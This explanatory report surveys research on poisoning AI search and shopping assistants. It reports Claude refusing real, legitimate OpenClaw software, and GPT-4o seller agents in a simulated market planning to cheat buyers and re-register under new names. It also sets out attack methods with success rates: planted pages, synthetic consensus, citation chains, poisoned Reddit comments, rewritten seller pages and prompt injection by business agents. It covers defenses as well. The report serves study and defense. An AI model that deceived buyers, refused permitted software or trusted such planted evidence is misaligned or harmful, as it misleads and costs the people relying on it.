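The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For five little-known travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a site that the assistants often cited and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always surfaced first. The best result on a rarely or never cited site took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a blog the researchers hosted themselves got no citations within a week. An attacker in a hurry therefore does better by posting on an established site, where moderators have a chance to stop the attack.

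Companies sell planted web pages as a service. Liu and colleagues found 13 that advertised help with visibility in AI answers, though two were general marketing firms. The researchers paid one company $14 to promote an invented scientific imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, it had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. An hour later, the AI assistant Doubao cited one post and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase for a topic without competition, so it doesn't show how often such services work.

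Assistants can keep citing a planted page after it has been removed. The researchers deleted their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the ones about the Cactus Gravity Protocol four days later.

### From citation to endorsement

Buying an imaginary antivirus program is more likely to cost a user money than reading about an imaginary fuel-tank protocol. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues tested whether planted pages could get models to recommend invented brands. They used 44 requests for advice about health, finance, law and consumer software, such as which password manager to use.

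The researchers tested thirteen models on 308 cases each, running the 44 requests once with ordinary search results and once under each of six kinds of attack. They inserted their fake pages into saved Google results, so the pages never appeared on the real web. With ordinary results, no model recommended an invented brand.

The table shows the attack success rate, which here means the share of attacks after which the model recommended the brand.

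| Attack | What the attacker does | Average of 13 models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Hides commands to the model in parts of the page that human visitors don't see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claims | Hides false evidence in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | Recommends the brand in the short summary that search results show, but not on the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
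| Forged authority | Makes one page look like the work of an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic consensus | Publishes three apparently unrelated pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | Publishes a forged authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The models almost never followed hidden commands, so the safeguards against prompt injection seem to have worked. The more successful attacks supplied false evidence instead of commands, and the models drew their own recommendations from it.

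The success rate across all the attacks varied widely by model. It was 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. A company's cheaper models were sometimes much more vulnerable. For example, 12.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Sonnet. Gemini 3.5 Flash did somewhat better overall than the older Gemini 3 Flash but was more vulnerable to citation chains. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

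All these figures assume the attacker has already completed the first stage, because the model's first search always returned the planted material. In the two attacks with the highest average success rates, fake pages took up three of the ten results. On a topic with many good pages, an attacker might never get fake pages into the results. The rates therefore measure how well a model judges bad evidence, and they overstate the chance that a new fake page will mislead a given user.

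They also leave out partial successes. In 15% of the failed citation chains, the model's answer moved noticeably toward what the attacker wanted without recommending the brand. For example, it might describe an invented service as one option worth considering.

### Why fake agreement works

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The model recommended the brand 39% of the time with one page from the synthetic consensus attack, 55% with two, and 77% with three. Repeating the same forged-authority page two or three times made almost no difference. Whether the fake pages came first or last among the ten results also made little difference.

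Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeating a social media user's claim could make models prefer it to a government's. The models they tested were older and had to answer without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash apparently discounted an obvious copy, but it did not discount copies the attacker had disguised as a review, a news story and a forum post.

As Goldman's formula shows, agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent. If one marketer wrote all three pages, they would have appeared whether the product was good or bad, so they are no evidence of its quality. A model that cannot identify who wrote them may still treat them as strong evidence.

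Synthetic consensus is a small Sybil attack in which three fake authors are enough. To resist it, an assistant has to find out whether the pages have a common origin, which may not be clear from their text alone.

The two most resistant models seem to have avoided the influence of the planted pages in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the pages as looking coordinated, then answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini seldom searched more than once and appears to have relied on its training data. That works for password managers because the leading brands are well known, but it should work less well for products missing from the training data.

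### Rejecting real software

Another test supports this explanation. Some AI agents can install "skills", which are add-ons for tasks such as booking flights or running payroll. The researchers asked the same two models to recommend skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in ten situations where a bad choice could have serious consequences. They planted three pages that all recommended the same nonexistent skill.

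GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake skill all ten times and gave the exact command to install it. Across OpenClaw and two other skill systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 fake skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

Claude also did badly when there was no attack. With ordinary search results, it gave no useful answer in any of the ten OpenClaw cases. In eight of them it rejected OpenClaw itself, or the use of an OpenClaw skill, although the software is real. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the software could only read information, not book or pay for anything, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still usually failed to give a useful answer.

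The problem may be specific to OpenClaw. Claude did not wrongly reject anything in three clean tests with another agent, Hermes, or in eight with ordinary programming tools. These samples are small, but they show why attack success rate is an incomplete measure of an advisor. A model that rejected every unfamiliar product would score 0% but be useless to a shopper asking about a new shop. An attacker could also exploit such caution by filling a market with fake brands until the assistant distrusted the real ones too.

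### One comment in a popular thread

Getting a new page noticed is difficult, but an attacker can instead add a comment to a page that assistants already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this on deep-research agents in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). These agents write reports with citations and run many searches, which one would expect to make them harder to fool.

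The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a Comcast subscription or finding brunch. Pages that users can write or edit, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about which product to buy.

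To simulate a planted comment, the researchers added about 13 words to the search summary of one frequently retrieved page per topic. In one case, the extra words praised an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas, and the agent's report went on to call it "highly recommended". The overall success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(report names the restaurant) = P(agent retrieves the page) × P(report names the restaurant, if the agent retrieves the page)

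Across all topics, the overall rate for the agent Co-STORM was about 31% (60.6% × 50.6%), and the rates for the other two agents were 22% and 37%. When the researchers instead added a longer passage to the end of whole Reddit threads, the agents that retrieved it still named the invented product or service 30% to 53% of the time, although the passage made up less than 4% of the text they had collected.

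The attack worked poorly for some topics. The agents were reluctant to recommend an invented cryptocurrency, and almost no user-written pages came up repeatedly for weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues suspect that health authorities' websites dominate the search results for supplements. If so, good sources protect an assistant even when it is bad at recognizing fake ones.

All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may judge comments better. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant posting falsehoods on the real web, but they did check which sources two of them cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, although it could have read pages that it didn't cite.

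People already try this outside the laboratory. After a draft of the paper became public, a Reddit forum about medical supplements recognized that it was a target and changed its moderation. The researchers then simulated such an attack with 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. In 10% of its reports, Co-STORM recommended a compound that does not exist.

### Did the Pravda network groom chatbots?

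Governments also plant pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), in explaining why its developers filtered Russian-language training data, recounts that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites in February 2024 that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. This network, called Pravda, published the 3.6 million articles mentioned earlier. It seems to have published them mainly to get them into language models, not to attract human readers, a practice critics call "LLM grooming".

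In 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard's audits don't use only neutral questions, and the rate for those is probably lower.

Other researchers doubt the grooming explanation. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) cites a paper in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that argues chatbots refer to Kremlin disinformation because of information gaps, not manipulation. These gaps, or "data voids", are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If an assistant searches for a village that only Russian state media mention, it will find Russian state media, however many articles the Pravda network has published.

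The two explanations call for different remedies. If grooming is the problem, developers should keep the network's pages out of training data and search results. If data voids are the problem, another network can fill the gap after this one is removed, so assistants need to recognize when they have found no independent source.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, October 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims in data voids, which here means claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites but hardly anywhere else. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of these answers, and Mistral in 20%.

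One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Mistral sometimes answered yes and sometimes answered that there was no evidence. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Claude's answer counts as repeating the claim even though it would serve a reader well, so the 70% figure overstates how often the models misled people. The researchers chose the questions because good coverage was missing, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users ask such questions.

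The largest recent audit does not fully fit either explanation. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies of a NATO-accredited research center in Riga analyzed 18,263 answers that Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

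The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these hostile citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share did not rise before the election, although a coordinated campaign might have raised it. The hostile sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics, whereas a data void would produce the opposite pattern. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants retrieve pages in Russian. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of the Russian-language answers cited such sources.

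A citation count can't detect material that a model absorbed in training, or Pravda stories that other websites have copied, so the 1% figure doesn't prove that grooming has failed. It does make the network an unlikely explanation for most of the Russian state sources that these assistants cite. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told users that a source had ties to a state.

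Two other audits from 2026 found assistants using openly Russian sources. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to content from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian foundation created by Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

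Assistants can also miss good reporting that exists. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to BBC articles, while GPT-5 did so for 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for none. The paper suggests that this is partly because the BBC asks AI companies not to crawl its site and some comply. A topic can therefore be a data void for an assistant even though a person with a browser would find a reliable article in seconds, and propaganda sites have a strong incentive to let the crawlers in.

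Planted web pages have been linked to Israel as well as Russia. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published about a hundred reports in nine days, reportedly to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. An advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. This is evidence of an attempt to influence chatbots, but the effect on their answers is unknown.

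### What defenses cost

The simplest defense is to warn the model. Chen and colleagues instructed three models to examine sources, compare them and treat web content as potentially hostile. Attack success fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. The warning recommended looking for two or three independent sources, which a synthetic consensus appears to provide.

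The software around a model can also make attacks more likely to succeed. When the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw's standard setup, the success rate of forged authority rose by 31.8 percentage points, while it fell for the other two models. A defense that works for one assistant may therefore need to be tested again on another.

Blocking user-written sites would keep an assistant from using comments planted on them. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, Co-STORM's average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The reports' average grade, assigned by a model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, the grades mostly reflect how well a report is written, so they may not reflect the loss of firsthand experience, such as what people in Austin think of the city's restaurants.

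Blocklists of propaganda sites miss the same narratives when they appear on other sites. *SWARM* (2026) tested a blocklist on 2,183 search results in several languages. The blocklist caught 35% of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, and more than half of the pages it flagged did not support it. One page it missed was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz*, which no reasonable blocklist would include. Language models that read the pages did better.

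GDI tested Claude with and without a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers drew on those sites, and with it only one did. But the answers agreed with the contested claims about as often as before, in 10 and 13 of the 34 cases. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but it shows that removing the worst sources doesn't guarantee a better answer.

Filters that look for strange wording can backfire. They could catch some older attacks that used garbled text, but a planted comment written by a language model is fluent. Zhang and colleagues found that the planted text was more predictable to a language model than real users' posts were, so such a filter would remove honest comments first. A second model could read retrieved pages and look for manipulation. This would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it checked only user-written pages, and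 by 33% to 61% if it checked every page. The researchers estimated the number of extra calls but not how many planted comments the second model would catch.

Asking the assistant to review its own answer also looks unpromising. In Chen and colleagues' tests on consumer software, models that had fallen for an attack gave their own answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model that saw only the question and the answer gave them 0.30.

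The best results so far come from a defense built into the search process. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), Li, Shao and colleagues rewrote one of the pages retrieved for each question to make assistants more likely to cite it, for example by adding statistics and authoritative phrases. Without a defense, five models used the rewritten page as a source in an average of 50.3% of their answers. A general safety warning reduced this only to 47.0%. The warning helped more on GPT-5.5, but the model's use of legitimate evidence fell from 90% to 72% of its level without an attack.

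The researchers' own system, GEO Defender, works in two steps. First, a small model ranks the pages. It was trained on examples to place an original page above its rewritten version. The assistant then receives the top five pages and a list of lessons from earlier successes and mistakes, including signs of manipulation and cases where a suspicious-looking page turned out to be fine. With this system, the attacks' average success rate fell to 6.2%, and the assistants used 94% as much legitimate evidence as they did without an attack.

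The system also worked against rewriting methods that were new to it, but Li and colleagues tested a narrower problem than Chen and colleagues did. They counted a manipulation as successful if the assistant used the page as a source, whether or not it recommended anything. Each test included only one manipulated page, so the results don't show whether the defense would detect three fake pages that agree. A rewritten page can also be entirely accurate, and an honest publisher who adds statistics and references to help readers may rank lower because manipulators add them too.

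To detect fake agreement among pages, assistants need evidence about where the pages come from. Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, limiting how much any one site can contribute to an answer, giving less weight to new posts on sites that anyone can use, and looking for similar posts that appear at the same time. A limit per site would make answers worse on specialized subjects where one site is the best source, and giving less weight to new posts would delay the first honest warning about a fraudulent shop. These checks might have caught the $14 campaign, which put 13 posts on five platforms in under half an hour, but they would have more trouble with an attacker who spread the same posts over several months.

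## Shopping assistants that vouch for sellers

When shoppers ask an AI assistant where to buy something, it often tells them to trust a seller they have never heard of. In September 2026, Podqi tested how often such advice leads to a bad shop. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The questions included which websites were best for buying the brand and what its regional websites were. Podqi sells anti-counterfeiting services to brands, so it benefits from alarm about fake shops.

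### Risky shops in ordinary answers

Landymore reported that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. According to the fullest account, Antipov's *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026), Podqi classed a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, seemed to sell counterfeits, or was an abandoned web address, which does no harm until a fraudster takes it over. Podqi counted every mention of such a site, even in a warning.

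About 9% of the 6,795 answers mentioned a risky site. Of these, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. The assistants recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers. When ChatGPT mentioned a risky site, it gave a warning 24% of the time. If Podqi asked each assistant about the same number of questions, Gemini and Perplexity together gave a warning only about 3% of the time when they mentioned one. Perplexity once called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

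These rates can change quickly. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing that Podqi ran in the same month. Podqi also wrote the questions itself, so the results don't show how often real shoppers see such sites, click on them or lose money. Google and OpenAI responded that they were still improving their protections, and Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests.

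A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, from the security company Netcraft, counted only links to sites that attackers controlled and found them in 1.7% of 2,905 answers. Netcraft asked how to reach a brand's online accounts, not where to shop, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Perplexity did worst in both. Only 0.28% of the links in Netcraft's test were malicious, but answers contained seven links on average. If each link's risk is independent, an answer with seven links has about a 2% chance of including at least one malicious link.

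### Why small brands and regional sites do worse

When Podqi asked about regional websites and international delivery, 16% of the answers included risky sites. Well-known brands had about half the rate of smaller ones. Both patterns make sense if the assistant picks the page that best matches the question. A famous brand has an official site, thousands of articles that link to it and many established retailers, while a small brand may have few pages. If a small brand has no Norwegian site and a fraudster registers its name with "Norway" added, the fraudster's site is probably the best match on the web for a question about the brand's Norwegian site.

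This is a data void, a topic on which little reliable information is available, in this case about shops. The question "What are their regional websites?" makes the problem worse because it assumes that such sites exist. The assistants sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. A fraudster could register an invented address and wait for the assistant to repeat it.

Scammers can also take advantage when a brand closes its website. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned shops in ChatGPT's answers. Some copied the British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley, which went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next absorbed the brand, which no longer has its own official website, but people still search for it. The clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered nothing and stole card details.

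Ask Silver also found clones of the home furnishings retailer Dunelm, which is still in business and has an official site, so the scam doesn't depend on a missing official site. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that scammers may have "poisoned" the language model behind ChatGPT. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT found the clones while searching the web, since Russell & Bromley had collapsed only five months earlier. In that case, better checks on search results could help without retraining the model.

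### Would ordinary search be safer?

To answer that, someone would have to put Podqi's questions to a search engine at the same time and count risky shops by the same rules. Landymore notes that fraudsters can manipulate search engines too, but neither he nor Antipov reports such a comparison. The closest evidence is the study by Zhang, Ye and colleagues described earlier, which rated websites in general rather than shops. In that study, AI search services cited sources that were no more credible overall than those of Google and Bing.

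Even if search engines and AI assistants showed fraudulent shops equally often, shoppers might respond differently. A search page lists a clone of a real store among other results, while an assistant that calls the clone the official store endorses it and may show the shopper no alternatives.

Asking a second assistant may help, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* asked Google's AI and ChatGPT 132 product questions three times each and found that they agreed only 47% of the time. This disagreement may not mean the assistants are usefully independent, because much of it may be variation that either would show on its own. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that when the marketing agency Fractl asked the same question twice, about half the suggested brands changed. Variation also doesn't imply resistance to fraud, because in Fractl's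 experiment, models recommended an invented company in up to 100% of test runs.

### What sellers can do with their own text

An established company can mislead an assistant just by rewriting its own product page, which the assistant will probably read anyway. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such rewriting can distort a recommendation.

The researchers wrote 600 requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors, office chairs and software that transcribes meetings. For each request, they used ChatGPT's shopping research to collect real candidates and web pages about them. GPT-5.5 then labeled which requirements were essential and which products met them. The tested models never saw these labels. The researchers picked three weaker products per request and had GPT-5.5 rewrite one seller-controlled page for each, one at a time. The product's real features,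 the other candidates and all the other pages stayed the same.

Suppose a company needs transcription software whose cheapest plan includes single sign-on. A seller whose cheapest plan lacks it can lie about this, leave it out, or bury it under awards and popularity figures. The seller can also make its own page look like an independent buyer's guide. Wen and colleagues combined such techniques into 22 attacks, eight of which imitated realistic pages.

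The table shows the average effect of the eight realistic attacks compared with a truthful page in the same format, so the differences are not due to the layout or length of the text.

| Model | Weak product in top three: truthful page | Weak product in top three: manipulated page | First choice breaks a requirement: truthful page | First choice breaks a requirement: manipulated page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
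| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

The paper's headline figures are maximums from different models. One attack on Devstral raised promotion by 83.2 percentage points, and a different attack on Qwen raised the share of first choices that broke a requirement by 63.8 points. But the averages are nearly as high. Even without manipulation, the models' first choice broke a requirement in 17% to 41% of cases.

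The manipulation rarely pushed the best-matching products out of the top three. On the three smaller models, the share of lists with at least one such product in the top three fell by at most 3.3 percentage points on average. Shoppers could often still find a good product by comparing all three suggestions, but would usually get something unsuitable if they bought the first.

These success rates are much higher than those in Chen and colleagues' tests with invented brands. Wen and colleagues started with products that a shopping assistant had already found, and made sure the model read the manipulated page. Three of their four models were also fairly small. The results show what can happen once a seller's page reaches the model, but they don't measure how often shoppers get bad advice.

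### Can a platform detect the manipulation?

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who add persuasive text to their listings in *SCI-Defense*. For most questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini ranked ten Amazon products or web passages. The attacker could change only the last item, and had up to five attempts to improve the added text by checking how the model ranked it. The attacked item reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without an attack.

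In one example, added text moved an engine hose from tenth place to first. The text imitated a review by a customer who had tried several brands and found that the others failed. To catch such text, Yu and colleagues had a model score each listing for five kinds of persuasion: appeals to authority, popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. A high score for one kind was usually enough to move a listing to the bottom.

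The system caught 90% of attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96% of those written as reviews. It also flagged 1.2% of honest texts. If 10 of 1,000 listings were manipulated, the system would catch about nine of them and also flag about 12 honest ones. Platforms would therefore need an appeals process, and the system helps by recording why it flagged each listing. TopCited.ai, the company the paper is affiliated with, already uses the method.

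The system measures persuasion and does not check whether claims are true. It flagged about 3% of listings with added statistics and 2% of those rewritten in a more confident tone. It caught one of 120 texts that claimed a product suited every imaginable use. However, such texts moved the rankings much less than the optimized arguments did.

Detection was harder in a broader comparison. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways of changing an item's description, using 729 items, mostly products. Four small or older language models ranked the items, with the same instructions throughout. The researchers shuffled each list ten times because models favor items in certain positions.

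A seller doesn't need inside knowledge of an assistant to influence it. The most effective method was trial and error, in which one model wrote persuasive additions and kept those that the ranking system scored best. This moved 24% of items to first place on the main model. A general rewrite of the description, with no access to the ranking system, moved 22%. Methods that used the model's internal workings moved 10% at most and often produced garbled text that was easy to detect.

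Nimase and colleagues then asked another model whether each description was trying to influence a ranking system. They set it to flag 6% of the original descriptions. It caught 60% of the trial-and-error additions when one model wrote them, but only 22% when a different model did. It caught 31% of the general rewrites, while a simple list of promotional words caught 74%. Together, the two filters flagged 10% of the originals, and the attack that was hardest to filter still kept nearly half its average gain.

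The two groups also got different results for particular methods. Nimase and colleagues' filter flagged 74% of descriptions with added statistics, while Yu and colleagues' system almost always missed such descriptions. The filters checked for different things and were set to allow different numbers of false alarms, so a platform can't assume that a detector will work as well on its own listings as it did in the paper that introduced it.

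Success rates depend just as much on the test. When Nimase and colleagues used their own procedure to rescore unchanged texts from an earlier attack, the average gain was a fifth of what the original procedure had shown. The 83 points in *SafeGEO* and the 24% in *GEO-BENCH* therefore do not show that one kind of manipulation is three times as powerful as the other.

### What the assistant can do for the shopper

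An assistant can also check sellers' claims before it ranks the products. When Wen and colleagues told the models to list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking, Qwen put the weak product in its top three 39% of the time instead of 78%. Gemma's rate fell from 80% to 50%, and Devstral's only from 91% to 73%. All three rates were still far higher than with a truthful page.

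Asking for reasons and citations without this prior check was much less reliable. It made Qwen and Devstral promote the weak product slightly more often. Gemma promoted it less often, but also included a best-matching product in its top three only 50% of the time, down from 68%. This may be because a manipulated page already contains reasons the assistant can cite. A shopper who asks an assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation could get a summary of the seller's own claims, with citations.

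### When sellers use agents too

Some assistants can now buy products as well as recommend them. Manic's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026) tested nine models on a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought a plainly fake deal on 37% of the trips, though Claude Opus never did. Resisting fakes is valuable only if the agent still accepts genuine offers, and Claude rejected real software in Chen and colleagues' tests.

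Unlike a web page, a seller's agent can adapt its pitch during a conversation. Microsoft Research's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, simulates a market in which customers' assistants deal with business agents. Some business agents tried to manipulate the assistants with fake credentials, false claims of popularity, attempts to stoke fear of competitors, or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the malicious businesses under prompt injection, and the two small models also paid those businesses more when they used fake credentials or claimed to be popular. The models tended to accept the first offer they received, so a seller could gain more by answering quickly than by offering better value.

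The researchers had designed these businesses to cheat. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, instead gave GPT-4o sellers a profit motive and a rating system, without telling them to exploit it. Sellers knew whether each product was good or bad, but buyers, also run by GPT-4o, saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. A seller earned $4 for honestly selling a good product, $1 for honestly selling a bad one, and $6 for passing off a bad product as a good one, which cost the buyer $4.

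The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before the sellers acted. All of the sellers showed an intention to cheat near the end of the simulation, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. Of the sellers, 63% showed an intention to start again under a new name (whitewashing), and 43% to cheat before the first ratings appeared. These figures measure stated plans, some of which the questions may have suggested. But the sellers did cheat, and about 13% of sales were bad products advertised as good.

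In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the deposit if it was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, a seller earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average by lying and $4 by selling a good product honestly, so lying earns less once *p* exceeds 25%. False sales fell to about 3%, and both buyers and sellers did better on average.

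Each version ran only five times, and the results depended heavily on the setup. In later runs, which let sellers message each other and added financial pressure, cheating under ratings alone was much rarer than in the original runs. Under pressure from a price war, the deposits barely reduced it further. The simulation shows that a model can find the weaknesses of a rating system without being told to look for them, but it isn't a forecast of how often sellers' agents will cheat. The payoffs made lying the most profitable strategy, so a model pursuing profit had an obvious reason to lie.

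### Who pays the advisor

An assistant can also give biased advice because its operator earns money from sellers. TRUSTe and the bond-rating agencies took fees from the businesses they judged, and their standards suffered. An operator that receives a share of each purchase has a similar conflict, because it earns nothing when the assistant warns a user not to buy. It may also earn more from one honest shop than from another.

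In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let shoppers buy from some sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Those sellers paid a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI disclosed the fee and said it did not influence product results. But when several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. Although OpenAI presented this as a convenience for users, it could give sellers who agreed to pay the fee an advantage over those who did not.

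Advertising could also influence an assistant's recommendations. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for US users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommended. Users can identify a labeled ad, but they can't tell from the label whether advertising revenue has affected the unlabeled answer above it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep ads and sponsored links out of Claude.

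The conflict is more obvious when a shop owns the assistant. Fortune (2025) describes a test in which Bloomberg asked several assistants to suggest a Christmas gift for a mother. Walmart's Sparky recommended a pink hooded bathrobe, while ChatGPT recommended a robe from Victoria's Secret. Few people would expect Walmart's assistant, or a salesperson in its stores, to send them to a competitor. A general assistant seems more independent, so users may be less likely to take its commercial interests into account.

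Outsiders could test for this bias by comparing how often the assistant recommends sellers that pay its operator and sellers that don't, when both offer the same product at the same price with similar delivery and ratings. They would need a public list of which sellers pay and how much. Without one, a researcher who sees an assistant favor a shop can't easily tell whether the cause is a fee, a persuasive product page or a better shop.

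## A public reputation registry for AI agents

AI agents now buy data, software services and other work from one another, often without a person approving each purchase. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that x402, a payment system, processed more than 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026. An agent that needs a document translated may find a seller it has never dealt with, run by someone it can't identify. If it pays and the seller sends nothing, the buying agent's owner loses the money. The standards that let agents exchange messages and payments don't help an agent decide whether a stranger will deliver.

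*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a public system for deciding whether to trust an AI agent. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard. It went live in January 2026.

### Three registries and no central rater

ERC-8004 runs on blockchains, which are databases that many computers keep identical copies of, so no single company can alter or delete entries. Anyone can read a blockchain or pay a small fee to add an entry. Blockchains can also run small programs, called smart contracts, that apply fixed rules to new entries. ERC-8004 defines three smart contracts, each of which keeps a public list.

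The Identity Registry gives each agent a number that links to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The owner can sell this number with the agent's ratings still attached, so a fraudster could buy a good record.

The Reputation Registry lets any account rate an agent, except accounts belonging to the agent's owner or authorized operators. A rating consists of a number, up to two tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with evidence. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but the entry stays visible.

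The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a checker might put down a deposit, repeat the job, and lose the deposit if it reports falsely. The designers wanted security to increase with the stakes, from low-stakes tasks like ordering a pizza to high-stakes ones like a medical diagnosis. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no Validation Registry in operation on the three blockchains it studied, so agents there could rely only on the ratings.

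The registry's designers wanted agents from different companies to deal with one another without first trusting a common authority. When they discussed the first draft with other developers in the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one participant warned that a single overall score is "dangerous" because it encourages monopoly. Another argued that an agent has no universal level of trustworthiness, since Alice may trust Bob more than Charlie does, and only for some tasks. One of the designers wrote that nobody would rely on a single rating, because people would always combine many ratings and filter them by reviewer.

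The registry therefore publishes the ratings and leaves the scoring to outside services. In principle, this avoids a single point of failure, because an agent that distrusts one scoring service can switch to another that uses the same ratings.

The designers considered requiring proof of payment for ratings but rejected the idea, partly because some services are free or take payment in other ways. A later draft on Ethereum's standards website capped ratings at 100 and required the rated agent's signed permission for each reviewer. According to the draft, false identities could still inflate an agent's reputation. Developers later argued in the *ERC-8004* discussion that the permission rule hindered feedback without solving this problem, since a dishonest agent could approve its own fake customers and refuse real ones. The version now in use has neither the cap nor the permission rule.

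### Many registrations, few services

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the Identity and Reputation Registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from their launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. On BSC, 76 accounts wrote all 29,444 ratings.

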